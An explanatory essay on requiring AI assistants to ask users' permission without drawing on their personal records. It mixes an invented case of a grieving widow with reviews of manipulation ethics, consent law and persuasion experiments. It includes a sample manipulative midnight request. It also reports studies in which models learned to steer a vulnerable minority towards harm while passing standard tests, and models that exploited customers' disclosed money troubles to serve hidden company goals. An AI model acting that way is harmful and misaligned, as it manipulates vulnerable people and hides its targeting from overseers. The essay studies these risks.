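# Barring an AI from using its model of a person when requesting consent

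## What a blind consent request is and why it is proposed

A blind consent request is a request for permission that an AI system makes without using what it has recorded or inferred about the person it is asking. The idea concerns AI assistants that keep long records of their users and also act for them, sending messages, buying things and moving money. Such an assistant sometimes has to ask before it acts, and it could use its records to phrase the question so that the user says yes. As a safeguard, a separate program or a separate copy of the model would write the question without ever receiving the records. The proposal is not an established practice, and it combines ideas from medical ethics, the philosophy of manipulation and discussions of AI safety.

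In an invented case, Joan is seventy-one and has talked most days for two years to an AI assistant on her phone, about recipes, her knees, her daughter Claire and her husband Tom, who dealt with the household bills. Tom died five weeks ago. Since then Joan has written mostly after eleven at night. She has told the assistant that she can't face the post, that an overdue electricity bill made her cry, and that she hates being a burden to Claire. The assistant already reminds her of due dates. It now asks for standing authority to pay bills from her bank account without checking with her each time.

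A system with all of that to hand might send this, at twenty to midnight on the day of the overdue bill:

> You've had so much to carry since Tom died, and he'd hate to think of you lying awake over the electricity. Let me look after the bills from now on, the way he did. You won't need to trouble Claire with any of it. Shall I start tonight?

A blind requester would send this, at ten in the morning on the day after any user links a bank account:

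> This assistant is asking for permission to pay household bills from your linked bank account without checking with you each time. It could pay up to £300 per bill and would notify you after each payment. You can cancel this at any time under Settings. If you say no, you will go on getting reminders and paying bills yourself. Do you want to give this permission? Yes / No / Ask me another time

Nothing in the midnight message is false, and Joan may well be better off if she agrees. It leaves out the spending limit, how to cancel and what happens if she refuses, but a rule that every request must state its terms would fix that without blindness. The blind rule is meant to prevent the use of Tom's wishes, Claire's burden and the late hour, which would remain even if the message stated its terms.

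Joan's records could also shape more than the wording. The assistant could send the plain message word for word, but send it on the night she cried. Or it could use the records to choose what to ask, asking for standing authority instead of a single electricity payment because she seems too tired to argue. So the content of a blind request, its timing and the choice of what to ask must not depend on her personal information, except for a short fixed list of permitted fields, such as the language she reads or a specific medical risk. Those fields are permitted because people also have a claim to hear about a decision in terms that suit them, and any other dependence on her information counts as a leak.

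### What the assistant holds about Joan

A consent request here means a message in which an AI system asks a person's permission to do something it may not do otherwise. A reminder that the gas bill is due on Friday is not a consent request. The user model is everything the system holds or can infer about the person. Its parts reach a language model, the kind of program behind most current assistants, by different routes. A language model writes each reply from the text it is given, called its context, and the general knowledge it gained in training.

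- The user profile consists of stored facts: Joan's age, her daughter's name, her habits and past choices. The assistant's software typically pastes these into the context ahead of her message, and the model reads them along with everything else.
- The conversation history is what she and the assistant have said to each other. The current session usually sits in the context as it stands. Two years of sessions are too long for that, so the software may keep stored memories, which are short notes on earlier talks or old passages that it looks up when a subject comes round again. Stuff's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026) carries the popular version of the worry, that chatbots can mine hundreds of past conversations about relationships, health and money.
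- Inferred attributes are things Joan never stated. From her spelling, the hour and the length of her messages a model may work out that she is elderly, lonely or not sleeping. These need not exist in any file.

An engineer can withhold a profile or a set of memories by leaving them out of the prompt. Inferred attributes are harder to withhold, because the blind requester can infer them again from any sentence of Joan's that it sees. The strict version of the proposal therefore gives the requester only the permitted fields and withholds even her latest message.

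A blind request can still be unfair. The rule governs what the asker knows, and a message written without any knowledge of Joan can still push her: "Nine in ten customers have already protected their home. Don't risk being cut off." The same message could go to every user and would play on their fear of the dark and their wish to do as others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, notes some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon could exploit that without knowing anything about the patient. The same problem concerns researchers who study chatbots in clinical trial recruitment. SciBiome's *New paper*, a notice of an article in the journal *Research Ethics*, discusses whether language models can talk to prospective participants without quietly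 steering them. Making requests blind doesn't settle that question. It addresses steering tailored to one person, and experiments can measure how much the tailoring adds.

### Why the yes needs protecting

If the assistant moves £140 out of Joan's account without her permission, the company behind it has taken her money, but if she agreed, the same transfer is a service. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) describes consent as a power that looks magical, since a nod can remove long-standing barriers to what others may do. Much of the law depends on consent. Levinson and Pozen (2026) observe in *Disconsents* that in the United States it separates a contract from an unenforceable promise and a neighbour's visit from a trespass.

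Courts mostly treat consent as either present or absent, but Levinson and Pozen point out that its moral quality comes in degrees. It drops as the balance of power shifts towards the asker, as refusing gets harder, and as the person has worse information or is less able to use it. Joan, five weeks after a funeral, is already at a disadvantage in several of these ways before anyone writes to her. A blind request doesn't change that, but it can keep the asker from taking advantage of it.

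Using a model of a person to influence their consent is roughly what people mean by manipulation, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. They agree much less about which kinds of influence count as manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), an influential paper on online advertising and political campaigns, defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the choice.

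The definition distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons the person can think over, and from coercion, which removes the acceptable alternatives. Both of these happen in the open, and the person usually knows about them. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is only one kind of manipulation on this account, so someone can still manipulate with an entirely true message. A manipulator can also work on desires, emotions, or common mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to choose what others have chosen.

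Susser and colleagues use two advertisements to distinguish informing a person from exploiting a weakness. A doctor's contact details, shown to visitors to a health website, are unlikely to influence anybody covertly. Suppose instead that the doctor is a psychiatrist, and that the advertisement goes only to people suspected of being depressed, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst. The text could be identical, but the people who see it can't tell that they were selected or that the timing was chosen. Joan's midnight message has the same structure. She can see that it mentions Tom, but not that the system picked him out of two years of material because mentioning him was most likely to get a yes, or that it waited for a bad night. If the message had added "we are asking now because you are exhausted", she could have taken that into account.

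The fact that paying the bills would help her doesn't settle the matter. Susser and colleagues think the basic harm of manipulation is to the process of deciding, because a manipulated person may pursue ends she did not choose or act for reasons that are not her own. They think this harm occurs even when the manipulator means well and the target ends up better off. They don't claim that manipulation is always wrong, and they allow that saving a life might justify it.

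The best-known objection is that much manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but which most people would still call manipulative. Rival accounts treat manipulation either as trickery that leads a person into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. The midnight message looks manipulative on either account. It draws Joan's attention to her husband's wishes and away from the terms of the authority, and it pressures her to agree because refusing would mean troubling Claire.

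The word "intentionally" raises a difficulty more particular to software. A model trained on whatever wording gets the most acceptances may write the midnight message even though neither the model nor any person meant to exploit a widow. Michael Klenk's view, described in the same entry, fits this case better. He holds that a manipulator influences people without regard to whether the method shows them any reason to do what is wanted. A system tuned only for acceptance fits that description because its tuning ignores whether people are shown such reasons.

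These disputes are a reason to consider a rule about inputs. To judge whether each message's wording was covert, tricky, pressing or careless, a regulator would need a theory that philosophers have not agreed on. The regulator could check whether the writer had access to Joan's history without such a theory, although a rule based on access would also bar some harmless kindnesses, such as a condolence that Joan would have been glad to read.

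Mandava and Millum (2013) argue in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* that consent obtained by manipulation can still be valid. They list five conditions for valid informed consent: the person has the capacity to decide, receives certain information, understands what the act is, decides voluntarily, and indicates agreement. Manipulation invalidates consent when it breaks one of these conditions. Lying about a drug's side effects does so because it defeats disclosure and understanding. In their contrasting case, a Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She gives because she feels she owes something in return, a motive she would reject on reflection. But she knows what he wants and could still walk on, so on their view her consent is valid, although he has disrespected her autonomy and so done her some wrong.

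By that reasoning, Joan's yes to the midnight message would probably be valid if the message stated its terms. The case for a blind request then has to be that the message wrongs her, not that her payments are invalid. That case is still fairly strong, because Mandava and Millum would permit manipulation in recruiting people for research only where the outcome is good enough and no ethically preferable means is available, and a company that can send the plain message usually has such a means. The case is harder to make if Joan would turn down the plain message and then lose her electricity.

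### The nearest existing proposals

In July 2023, Jennifer Bard, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, made the closest thing to a regulatory proposal. *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (Bard, 2023) calls for the United States to ban persuasive AI from the process of getting people's consent to biomedical research. US rules for such research grew out of the Tuskegee syphilis study, a government study notorious for its treatment of participants. The rules require an ethics board to approve in advance all the material a prospective participant will see. Bard argues that a system that adapts its presentation to each person leaves the board with nothing definite to approve. An on-screen avatar could appear as a prominent scientist to one patient and a film star to another, or adopt the patient's own manner of speaking in response to emotional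 cues. Bard adds that recruitment is a bottleneck in drug development, so sponsors have a strong motive to use whatever works.

Bard shows that the danger is possible and that the incentive exists, but gives no example of a trial that obtained consent this way. The companies mentioned in the piece advertise faster and more diverse recruitment, not manipulation. Two years later, Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical considerations if AI tools are used for informed consent*, quoted the consultant Lindsay McNair as saying that AI did not yet seem widespread in research consent, though pilot projects were under way. A review in the journal NEJM AI, announced in the MRCT Center's *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* (2026), starts from the fact that consent forms are long and written above most participants' reading level, which is a reason to want a system that can explain them.

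Bard asks for a ban and does not suggest a blind request. But the argument about ethics boards supports one, because a board can read a request beforehand if its text is the same for everyone. Bard treats research as an exception within US law, which otherwise does little to protect adults from manipulation unless someone deliberately deceives them. Extending the argument to Joan's bill payments therefore requires showing that a standing power over a bank account deserves the same care as research.

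Ramana Kumar comes to the problem from AI safety and states it more generally. In *Consent across power differentials*, a short and admittedly rough post, Kumar (2024) asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a great deal of control. The powerful party can manipulate any sign of those wishes, perhaps without meaning to. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting, and so determines the child's "choice" by choosing the setting. Kumar deliberately sets aside greed and malice, and the problem remains even if the babysitter loves the child.

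Kumar lists several forms of power, including force, the support of others, intelligence, speed, and knowledge, which covers private information. A blind request takes away the AI's private information for one message. The AI keeps its intelligence, and a capable model with no file on Joan can still predict rather well what moves people in general. One reply beneath Kumar's post remarks that powerful people who hate flattery still end up surrounded by flatterers, who learn not to sound like flatterers. A persuasive system could likewise learn to appear to follow an instruction to "sound neutral". The advantage of withholding Joan's history is that it removes information the system could use to persuade her.

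Another reply to the post argues that consent wrongly assumes each person is the best available judge of their own good. Its writer would want a superintelligence that was truly on their side to steer them away from dangers too complex for them to weigh, whether or not they had asked. Another commenter distrusts this as paternalism. The assumption seems safe enough for household bills, since Joan can understand a spending limit.

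Kumar offers no solution but guesses that one would involve ongoing dialogue and an inclusive community, and warns against treating consent as agreeing terms once and then acting. People need room to change their minds and to notice what they could not have foreseen. This matters for a standing authority, which Joan would grant in the worst weeks of her life and which would still be in force years later. The line about cancelling under Settings gives her a little of that room, and asking her again after six months, in the same plain words, would give her more.

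## What personal information adds to an AI's persuasiveness

A blind request can't use Joan's records, which might have made the message suit her better. Whether the rule is worth that loss depends partly on how much the records would have helped the assistant get a yes. If knowing about Tom and the late nights hardly changes what people agree to, the rule protects them from very little. Several research groups have run experiments close to this question. They have a language model argue with people or write to them, give it personal information only in some cases, and compare the results.

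Many of these studies report a persuasion effect, which is the average shift in opinion or choice that a message causes, measured in percentage points against a control group that did not receive it. If 58% of people who talked to the model agree with a policy, compared with 50% of people who did not, the effect is 8 points. The relevant measure for the blind rule is the difference between the effect with personal information and the effect without it.

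### Tailored against untailored messages

The early results conflicted. In four studies with 1,788 people, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the reader worked better than generic ones (described in Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*). Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's self-reported demographics and politics. Its messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones did no better than the untailored ones. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reviewed both results in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* and called the picture "fragmented".

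Kobi Hackenburg then led a much larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They instructed each model to persuade the person of a set position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

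The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to add the person's starting rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. Another was to train the model further on earlier conversations, about half of which came with that material plus nine more items, including age, education, party and trust in AI. The most elaborate used a separate scoring model. It read the same personal data and picked, from 12 or 20 draft replies, the one it predicted would persuade this person best. (With that method the personal data can shape a message even if the program writing the drafts has none of it, which matters for anyone who hopes to keep the writer ignorant.)

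Averaged over all methods and studies, personal data added 0.43 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is real, but no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies, and other factors mattered far more. Telling the model to use many facts and much evidence added 2.29 points over a bare instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after their initial training, were 3.50 points apart in persuasiveness.

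People who think personalization matters more usually cite a different figure, 81%, from the final version of the GPT-4 debate trial, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The trial matched 900 people with opponents for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts "astutely". People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

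Debating GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (interval 26.0% to 160.7%) compared with debating a human who had no personal information. That figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human with the effect of having the facts. For GPT-4 without the facts, the estimated increase over human debaters was 21.9%, but the interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%, which includes no difference.

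Dividing GPT-4's odds ratio with the facts (1.812) by its odds ratio without them (1.219) gives about 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by roughly half. Salvi and colleagues report P = 0.04 for this comparison, meaning a gap this large would turn up about one time in 25 if the facts made no difference. That result only narrowly passes the usual threshold, and it rests on 150 debates of each kind. The effect was also weaker on the topics where people held the strongest opinions, and there even the comparison with human debaters was not statistically significant.

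*AI's new power of persuasion*, EPFL's announcement of the working paper, gives the comparison group correctly, although its quotation from co-author Robert West, "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", is easier to remember. Later papers have been less accurate. Dalmiere and colleagues treat 81.2% as the increase from personalization when calculating the sample size for their own experiment. Their formula converts an 81.2% gain in odds into a standardized effect of 0.33. The GPT-4 against GPT-4 figure would give about 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect. Their own results don't suggest that a profile has much power by itself. All their models wrote texts tailored to the reader, and GPT-4's tailored texts moved the opinions of their 835 participants no more than a neutral text did.

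The results of the debate trial and the Hackenburg experiment may be compatible. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it had little room to present evidence or get the person to say more, and the six facts it was given in advance may have mattered more as a result. The debate trial is also small enough that the true effect could be much lower than its estimate.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,800 people each. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration in one and on politics in the school classroom in the other. Some people read a generic message, and others read one written to fit their traits and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or interviewed them about their own reasons for changing their views. Nearly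 all the approaches worked, shifting attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, but the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43 points. The finding is therefore compatible with the Hackenburg result, but hard to reconcile with the idea that a few personal facts make a message much more persuasive.

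Argyle and colleagues tested a standard set of demographic and political characteristics, but they acknowledge that background information that is difficult to obtain might make a model's messages more persuasive. Joan's assistant has that sort of information, because it has talked with her for two years about her husband and daughter. None of these experiments gave a model anything like it.

### Money and advertisements

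*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether messages could persuade people to give up money, rather than just change an opinion. Participants saw six social media posts, each asking for a donation to a different cancer charity, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were deliberately tailored to a different sort of person. Humans wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

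Among the 658 people in the first study, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. Among the 642 in the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a gap of about a quarter of a cent. The 13.7% pools posts by humans and by GPT-4.5, and the researchers reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first study. Only the human writers were new. They were members of the public writing for people like themselves, with a $10 prize for the best posts. So better tailoring by the AI can't explain why personalization worked the second time. Readers in the second study also rated GPT-4.5's generic and tailored posts equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7.

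In both studies, posts tailored to the wrong person did worse than correctly tailored ones, and readers penalized GPT-4.5's mismatched posts. An assistant with a mistaken model of Joan might therefore persuade her less than one with no model of her.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailoring with real advertisements on Meta's platforms rather than in a survey. Three language models wrote versions for four demographic groups by adapting the tone, adding themes the group was likely to care about, or choosing which parts of the source material to stress. None of these strategies significantly improved engagement over untailored advertisements, and some reduced it for certain groups. However, Meta's delivery software showed the tailored advertisements to the intended group up to 8% more. Nobody had told it whom to target, so a platform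 can reintroduce targeting after an advertisement is written.

People's survey responses to the advertisements also differed from their behavior, which may explain part of the early split. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you* that Matz and colleagues' results included readers' ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, along with willingness to pay or donate. Tailoring seems to improve ratings more than clicks.

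### What a model learns from the replies

The 0.43 points in the Hackenburg experiment measure what a profile adds for a model that is already reading the person's replies. The experiment's models held live conversations whether or not they had personal data, so a model without a profile could still read everything the person typed. People who are arguing about politics tend to type their reasons and worries. The small effect therefore doesn't show that Joan's records are nearly worthless to the assistant, or that a blind rule isn't worth the trouble.

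Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Effect of the message (points) | Effect of the chat (points) | Added by the exchange | Share of the chat's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2 | 10.1 | 2.94 | 29% |
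| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 3.60 | 34% |

If a chat moves people by about 10 points, the 0.43 points from a profile are about 4% of that effect, and the exchange itself accounts for about 30%. A rule that withheld Joan's profile but let the requester talk with her would remove only the profile's 4%. The strict version of the proposal removes both parts, since it also withholds her messages.

It also leaves much of the AI's persuasiveness in place. About 7 of the 10 points remain when a model that knows nothing about the reader writes a single message and receives no reply. This result is for political arguments, and the proportions may differ a lot for consent requests, but it gives some idea of how persuasive an AI can be without using a model of the person.

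The 30% is also more likely an upper bound than an estimate of what the model gains by reading the person, because a nine-minute chat differs from a 200-word message in other ways. The chat takes longer and contains more argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. In a chat, the model can also answer objections that almost anyone would raise, which requires no knowledge of the particular person. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing some participants the model's half of a conversation with somebody else, which would have the same length and facts but would not respond to anything they said. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

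Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, though their study should have been able to detect a difference of 3 points. Their conversations were short, with treatments lasting from a few seconds to a few minutes, and they used an older model. Those differences might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has shown that they do.

All of these conversations were between strangers, but Joan's assistant also has two years of conversation history. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, have come closest to testing what a history adds. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a summary of a long intake survey on personality, life events and habits for another, and no personal information for the rest. Repeated use affected how competent, useful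 and close to them people found the chatbot more than either kind of personalization did. The personalized groups did differ in how they sought advice and shared information.

Akbulut and colleagues did not try to persuade anyone, so their result is not a persuasion effect. But it suggests that much of Joan's trust in her assistant comes from using it every day, and a blind request from the assistant would still benefit from that trust.

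### What an average can hide

The 0.43 points are an average over tens of thousands of people, and many different situations produce the same average. Perhaps personal data makes everybody very slightly easier to persuade. Or it makes no difference to 98% of people and a large difference to the rest. If tailoring adds 20 points for 2% of people and nothing for everyone else, the average gain is

0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.4 points,

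which is almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

The two situations call for different policies. In the second case, a company that sent a tailored request to each of its million users would be pushing 20,000 of them hard, and about 4,000 would say yes who would otherwise have said no. Those 4,000 might well be people who are recently bereaved, confused or lonely, yet the average effect of 0.4 percentage points would reassure anyone monitoring it.

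The average gain limits how many people could have had a large one. If the average was at most 0.64 points, the top of the interval, and tailoring put no one off, then no more than 3.2% of people can have gained 20 points. If tailoring irritated some people, as it may have done with some groups in the advertising test, their losses would offset other people's gains in the average, and more than 3.2% could have gained 20 points.

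An ordinary experiment is badly suited to finding a small group of especially susceptible people. If half of all people agree to a plain request, an experimenter needs about 245,000 people in each arm to detect a rise of 0.4 percentage points by the usual statistical standards. An experimenter who already knows who the susceptible people are can test only them, with about 100 in each arm. Otherwise, the experimenter has to guess which characteristics to look at, while a model with access to everybody's records can search for them.

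None of this proves that a hidden group exists. Salvi and colleagues note that targeted persuasion works only if people respond differently to the same message, and that researchers dispute how much they do. Argyle and colleagues compared people with different starting opinions and found that the gaps between tailored, generic and conversational approaches were generally no larger in one group than in another. But those groups are broad, so the comparison would miss a vulnerable 2% scattered across them. A separate question is whether a trained model would find those people, which an experiment has examined.

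### Models that learned to pick out the vulnerable

Companies want to train chatbots on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down, because these are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model answered messages, another language model played the users and gave feedback, and the researchers adjusted the first model towards the answers that got positive feedback.

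In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs, violence or theft. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to go ahead. The text describing that minority contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the text describing the others contained hints that they made their own decisions. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else proper advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller shares. It also appeared when the researchers marked the minority in other ways, so it did not depend on the hint about gullibility.

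The model treated the two groups differently because that earned the most approval, though nobody had instructed it to look for vulnerable people. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this. The 2% model scored the same as the original model because averaging hid the damage, as it does in the sum above.

A company that trains its assistant on the answers to consent requests gives it this kind of feedback. The best argument in this literature for a blind requester is Williams and colleagues' explanation of why paid raters are harder to target than users. Companies also use paid raters to train models, but the model generally has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work across the whole population of raters.

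The experiment is limited because its users were programs, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable ones so that manipulation would be rewarded. They argue that even a tiny share of real people who reward bad advice would be enough to produce harmful behaviour, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it does not seem peculiar to Llama.

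Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2% result. The nearest later work, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), tested 15 models that companies had already released and trained in their usual ways. Jiang, Li and colleagues asked each model for advice on everyday decisions, as if it were the chat assistant on a company's website. They first recorded which of two options the model recommended by default, then added a sentence to the company's instructions telling it to get the customer to choose the other option. The customer's message came in matched versions that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now."

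Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. In one case, a customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the hidden goal, but with it, the model urged the customer to take the voucher and gave their lack of money as the reason. Across the nine open-source models, the rate of this kind of exploitation was 6.7 points higher when customers disclosed distress than when they said they felt calm, and disclosing money trouble raised it by 10.4 points.

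Customers who said they didn't understand such things were exploited slightly less than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so the behaviour is not inevitable in a capable model. But the other models did it without special training, given only one sentence of instructions and one disclosure.

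Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether it influenced anyone. They cite a separate 2026 study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and others, which found that a model's tendency to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it manipulates. They also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. The experiment compared advisers with and without a hidden objective, so it cannot show what personal information added.

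### Signals people do not know they are giving

A watch or headset can collect personal information that a person never puts into words, such as their pulse while they read a request. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what a chatbot can do with such signals. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured the pupils. In each of four spoken conversations, a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the readings and instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone to match and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. The headset looked and felt the same throughout.

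People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). Taken at face value, that effect is much larger than any in the studies of user profiles, but there are strong reasons for caution. The sample was very small (24 people recruited through a university), and the interval for the rise in odds runs from 1.5 times to 6.8 times. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the readings from the effect of the instructions to adapt. The chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions when sensing was on, and this change of manner may have moved people. Wei and colleagues say the result is not evidence that the chatbot recognized anyone's emotions.

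After two conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size. Before that, people rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the one without sensing. Afterwards the gap was 0.33. Yet the researchers found no matching drop in how far opinions moved. One participant who knew about the signals still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The announcement always came halfway through, so its effect cannot be separated from tiredness or practice. If the pattern holds up, it counts against relying on a notice such as "this message uses your personal information". The notice might make Joan find the message less persuasive without making her less likely to agree to it. The influence could still count as covert under Susser and colleagues' definition, even though the company had disclosed the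 practice.

### Opinions and donations stand in for permission

No experiment described so far involved asking anyone for permission to do something. The seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measured attitude change, intentions, compliance, support for policies and ratings of the message itself. The paper notes that these measures may differ in how close they come to actual behaviour.

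Consent may be harder to influence than opinion, because giving away control of a bank account has consequences and a survey rating doesn't. It may also be easier. People come to an argument about immigration with views they have defended before, but hardly anyone has a settled opinion on whether software should pay bills of up to £300 without asking. In the GPT-4 debates, the tailored model did best where opinions were weak or moderate. Joan can also agree with one tap, late at night, without anybody arguing the other side.

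Researchers have begun to study how people answer AI agents that ask for permission, but they haven't varied whether the requests are tailored to the person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a simulated day in which an assistant takes 18 actions to sort someone's inbox, get them to the airport and arrange their trip. Participants either allowed or denied each action, left the assistant to ask when it was unsure, or set standing rules in advance. Every group saw the same descriptions of the actions, so the experiment can't show the effect of tailoring them to each person.

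*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) had participants imagine they were training a future personal assistant, and asked them 20 questions about which data it could use. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant requested data the task did not need. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same study, with 203 participants in the United States. Their answers varied widely between people, and the same person would share their location with one app and refuse it to another. Few of the requests had an answer everyone agreed on, which leaves room for influence.

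An experiment to test the blind rule would be fairly easy to design. A company could send half of its users the blind request and the other half a request its assistant had written with access to their records, both asking for the same authority on the same terms. It would need to compare acceptance rates overall and within groups it had named beforehand, such as people with a recent death in the family, because the average could miss effects on them. Three months later, it would also need to send a plain reminder to everyone who accepted and compare how many cancel. A tailored request might win more acceptances by helping people see that the offer suits them, in which case they should still want the authority after the reminder. If they cancel at a much higher rate than the people who agreed to the blind request, the extra acceptances were probably not worth having.

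## Deciding which personal facts a request must still use

A request that takes no account of the person can leave out something they need to know. Suppose Joan's assistant asks permission to order an antibiotic that an online doctor has suggested. The message gives the price, pharmacy and delivery date, as it would for any user, but doesn't mention that the drug is a penicillin and that penicillin gives Joan a rash. If she says yes, she hasn't understood what she is agreeing to.

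Valid consent requires understanding, and what a person has to understand depends on their circumstances. This is the best argument against making requests completely blind to personal facts, and doctors' lawyers have had to deal with it for decades.

### What this patient would want to know

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned Nadine Montgomery, a pregnant woman with diabetes. Diabetic women have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't tell her about this risk. The lower courts had focused on the much smaller risk of grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court held that the doctor should have told her about the risk of dystocia itself and discussed a caesarean with her.

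Under the judgment, a doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risk in the treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would be likely to. The second test comes from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, about a risk of blindness in one eye. The patient was already blind in the other eye, so the risk mattered far more to her than to most people, and she had asked anxiously about what could go wrong.

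The judges added that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, because the risk's importance also depends on what the patient hopes to gain and how the harm would affect her life. Doctors must discuss the risks with the patient in terms she can understand. Bombarding her with technical information and collecting a signature does not meet this requirement.

The judgment governs medical treatment and puts no duty on Joan's assistant. But if we apply the same standard to her antibiotic, the request has to mention her allergy. A company couldn't avoid this by keeping the allergy from the requester, because the test covers what the asker ought to know, and the assistant as a whole has the allergy on record.

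The facts of the case also support the blind rule. The doctor's policy was not to mention shoulder dystocia, because she thought most diabetic women would then ask for a caesarean, which she believed was against their interests. She was deciding what to tell patients by predicting how they would answer. The court wanted her to use what she knew about a patient to work out what mattered to that patient. A rule for consent requests can let an AI use personal facts for that purpose, but forbid it to use them to predict a person's answer and choose what to tell them accordingly.

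### The case for tailoring more widely

Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, propose something like the particular-patient approach for consumer products and contracts. Companies and governments would use data about each person to choose which warnings to show. A pregnant woman would see the warnings most relevant to her, and a man in his seventies would see a different set. Family doctors and small-town pharmacists used to choose warnings to suit patients they knew well, but most consumers now get the same notice as everyone else. Porat and Strahilevitz think the most powerful criticisms of disclosure rules are really criticisms of giving everyone the same disclosure.

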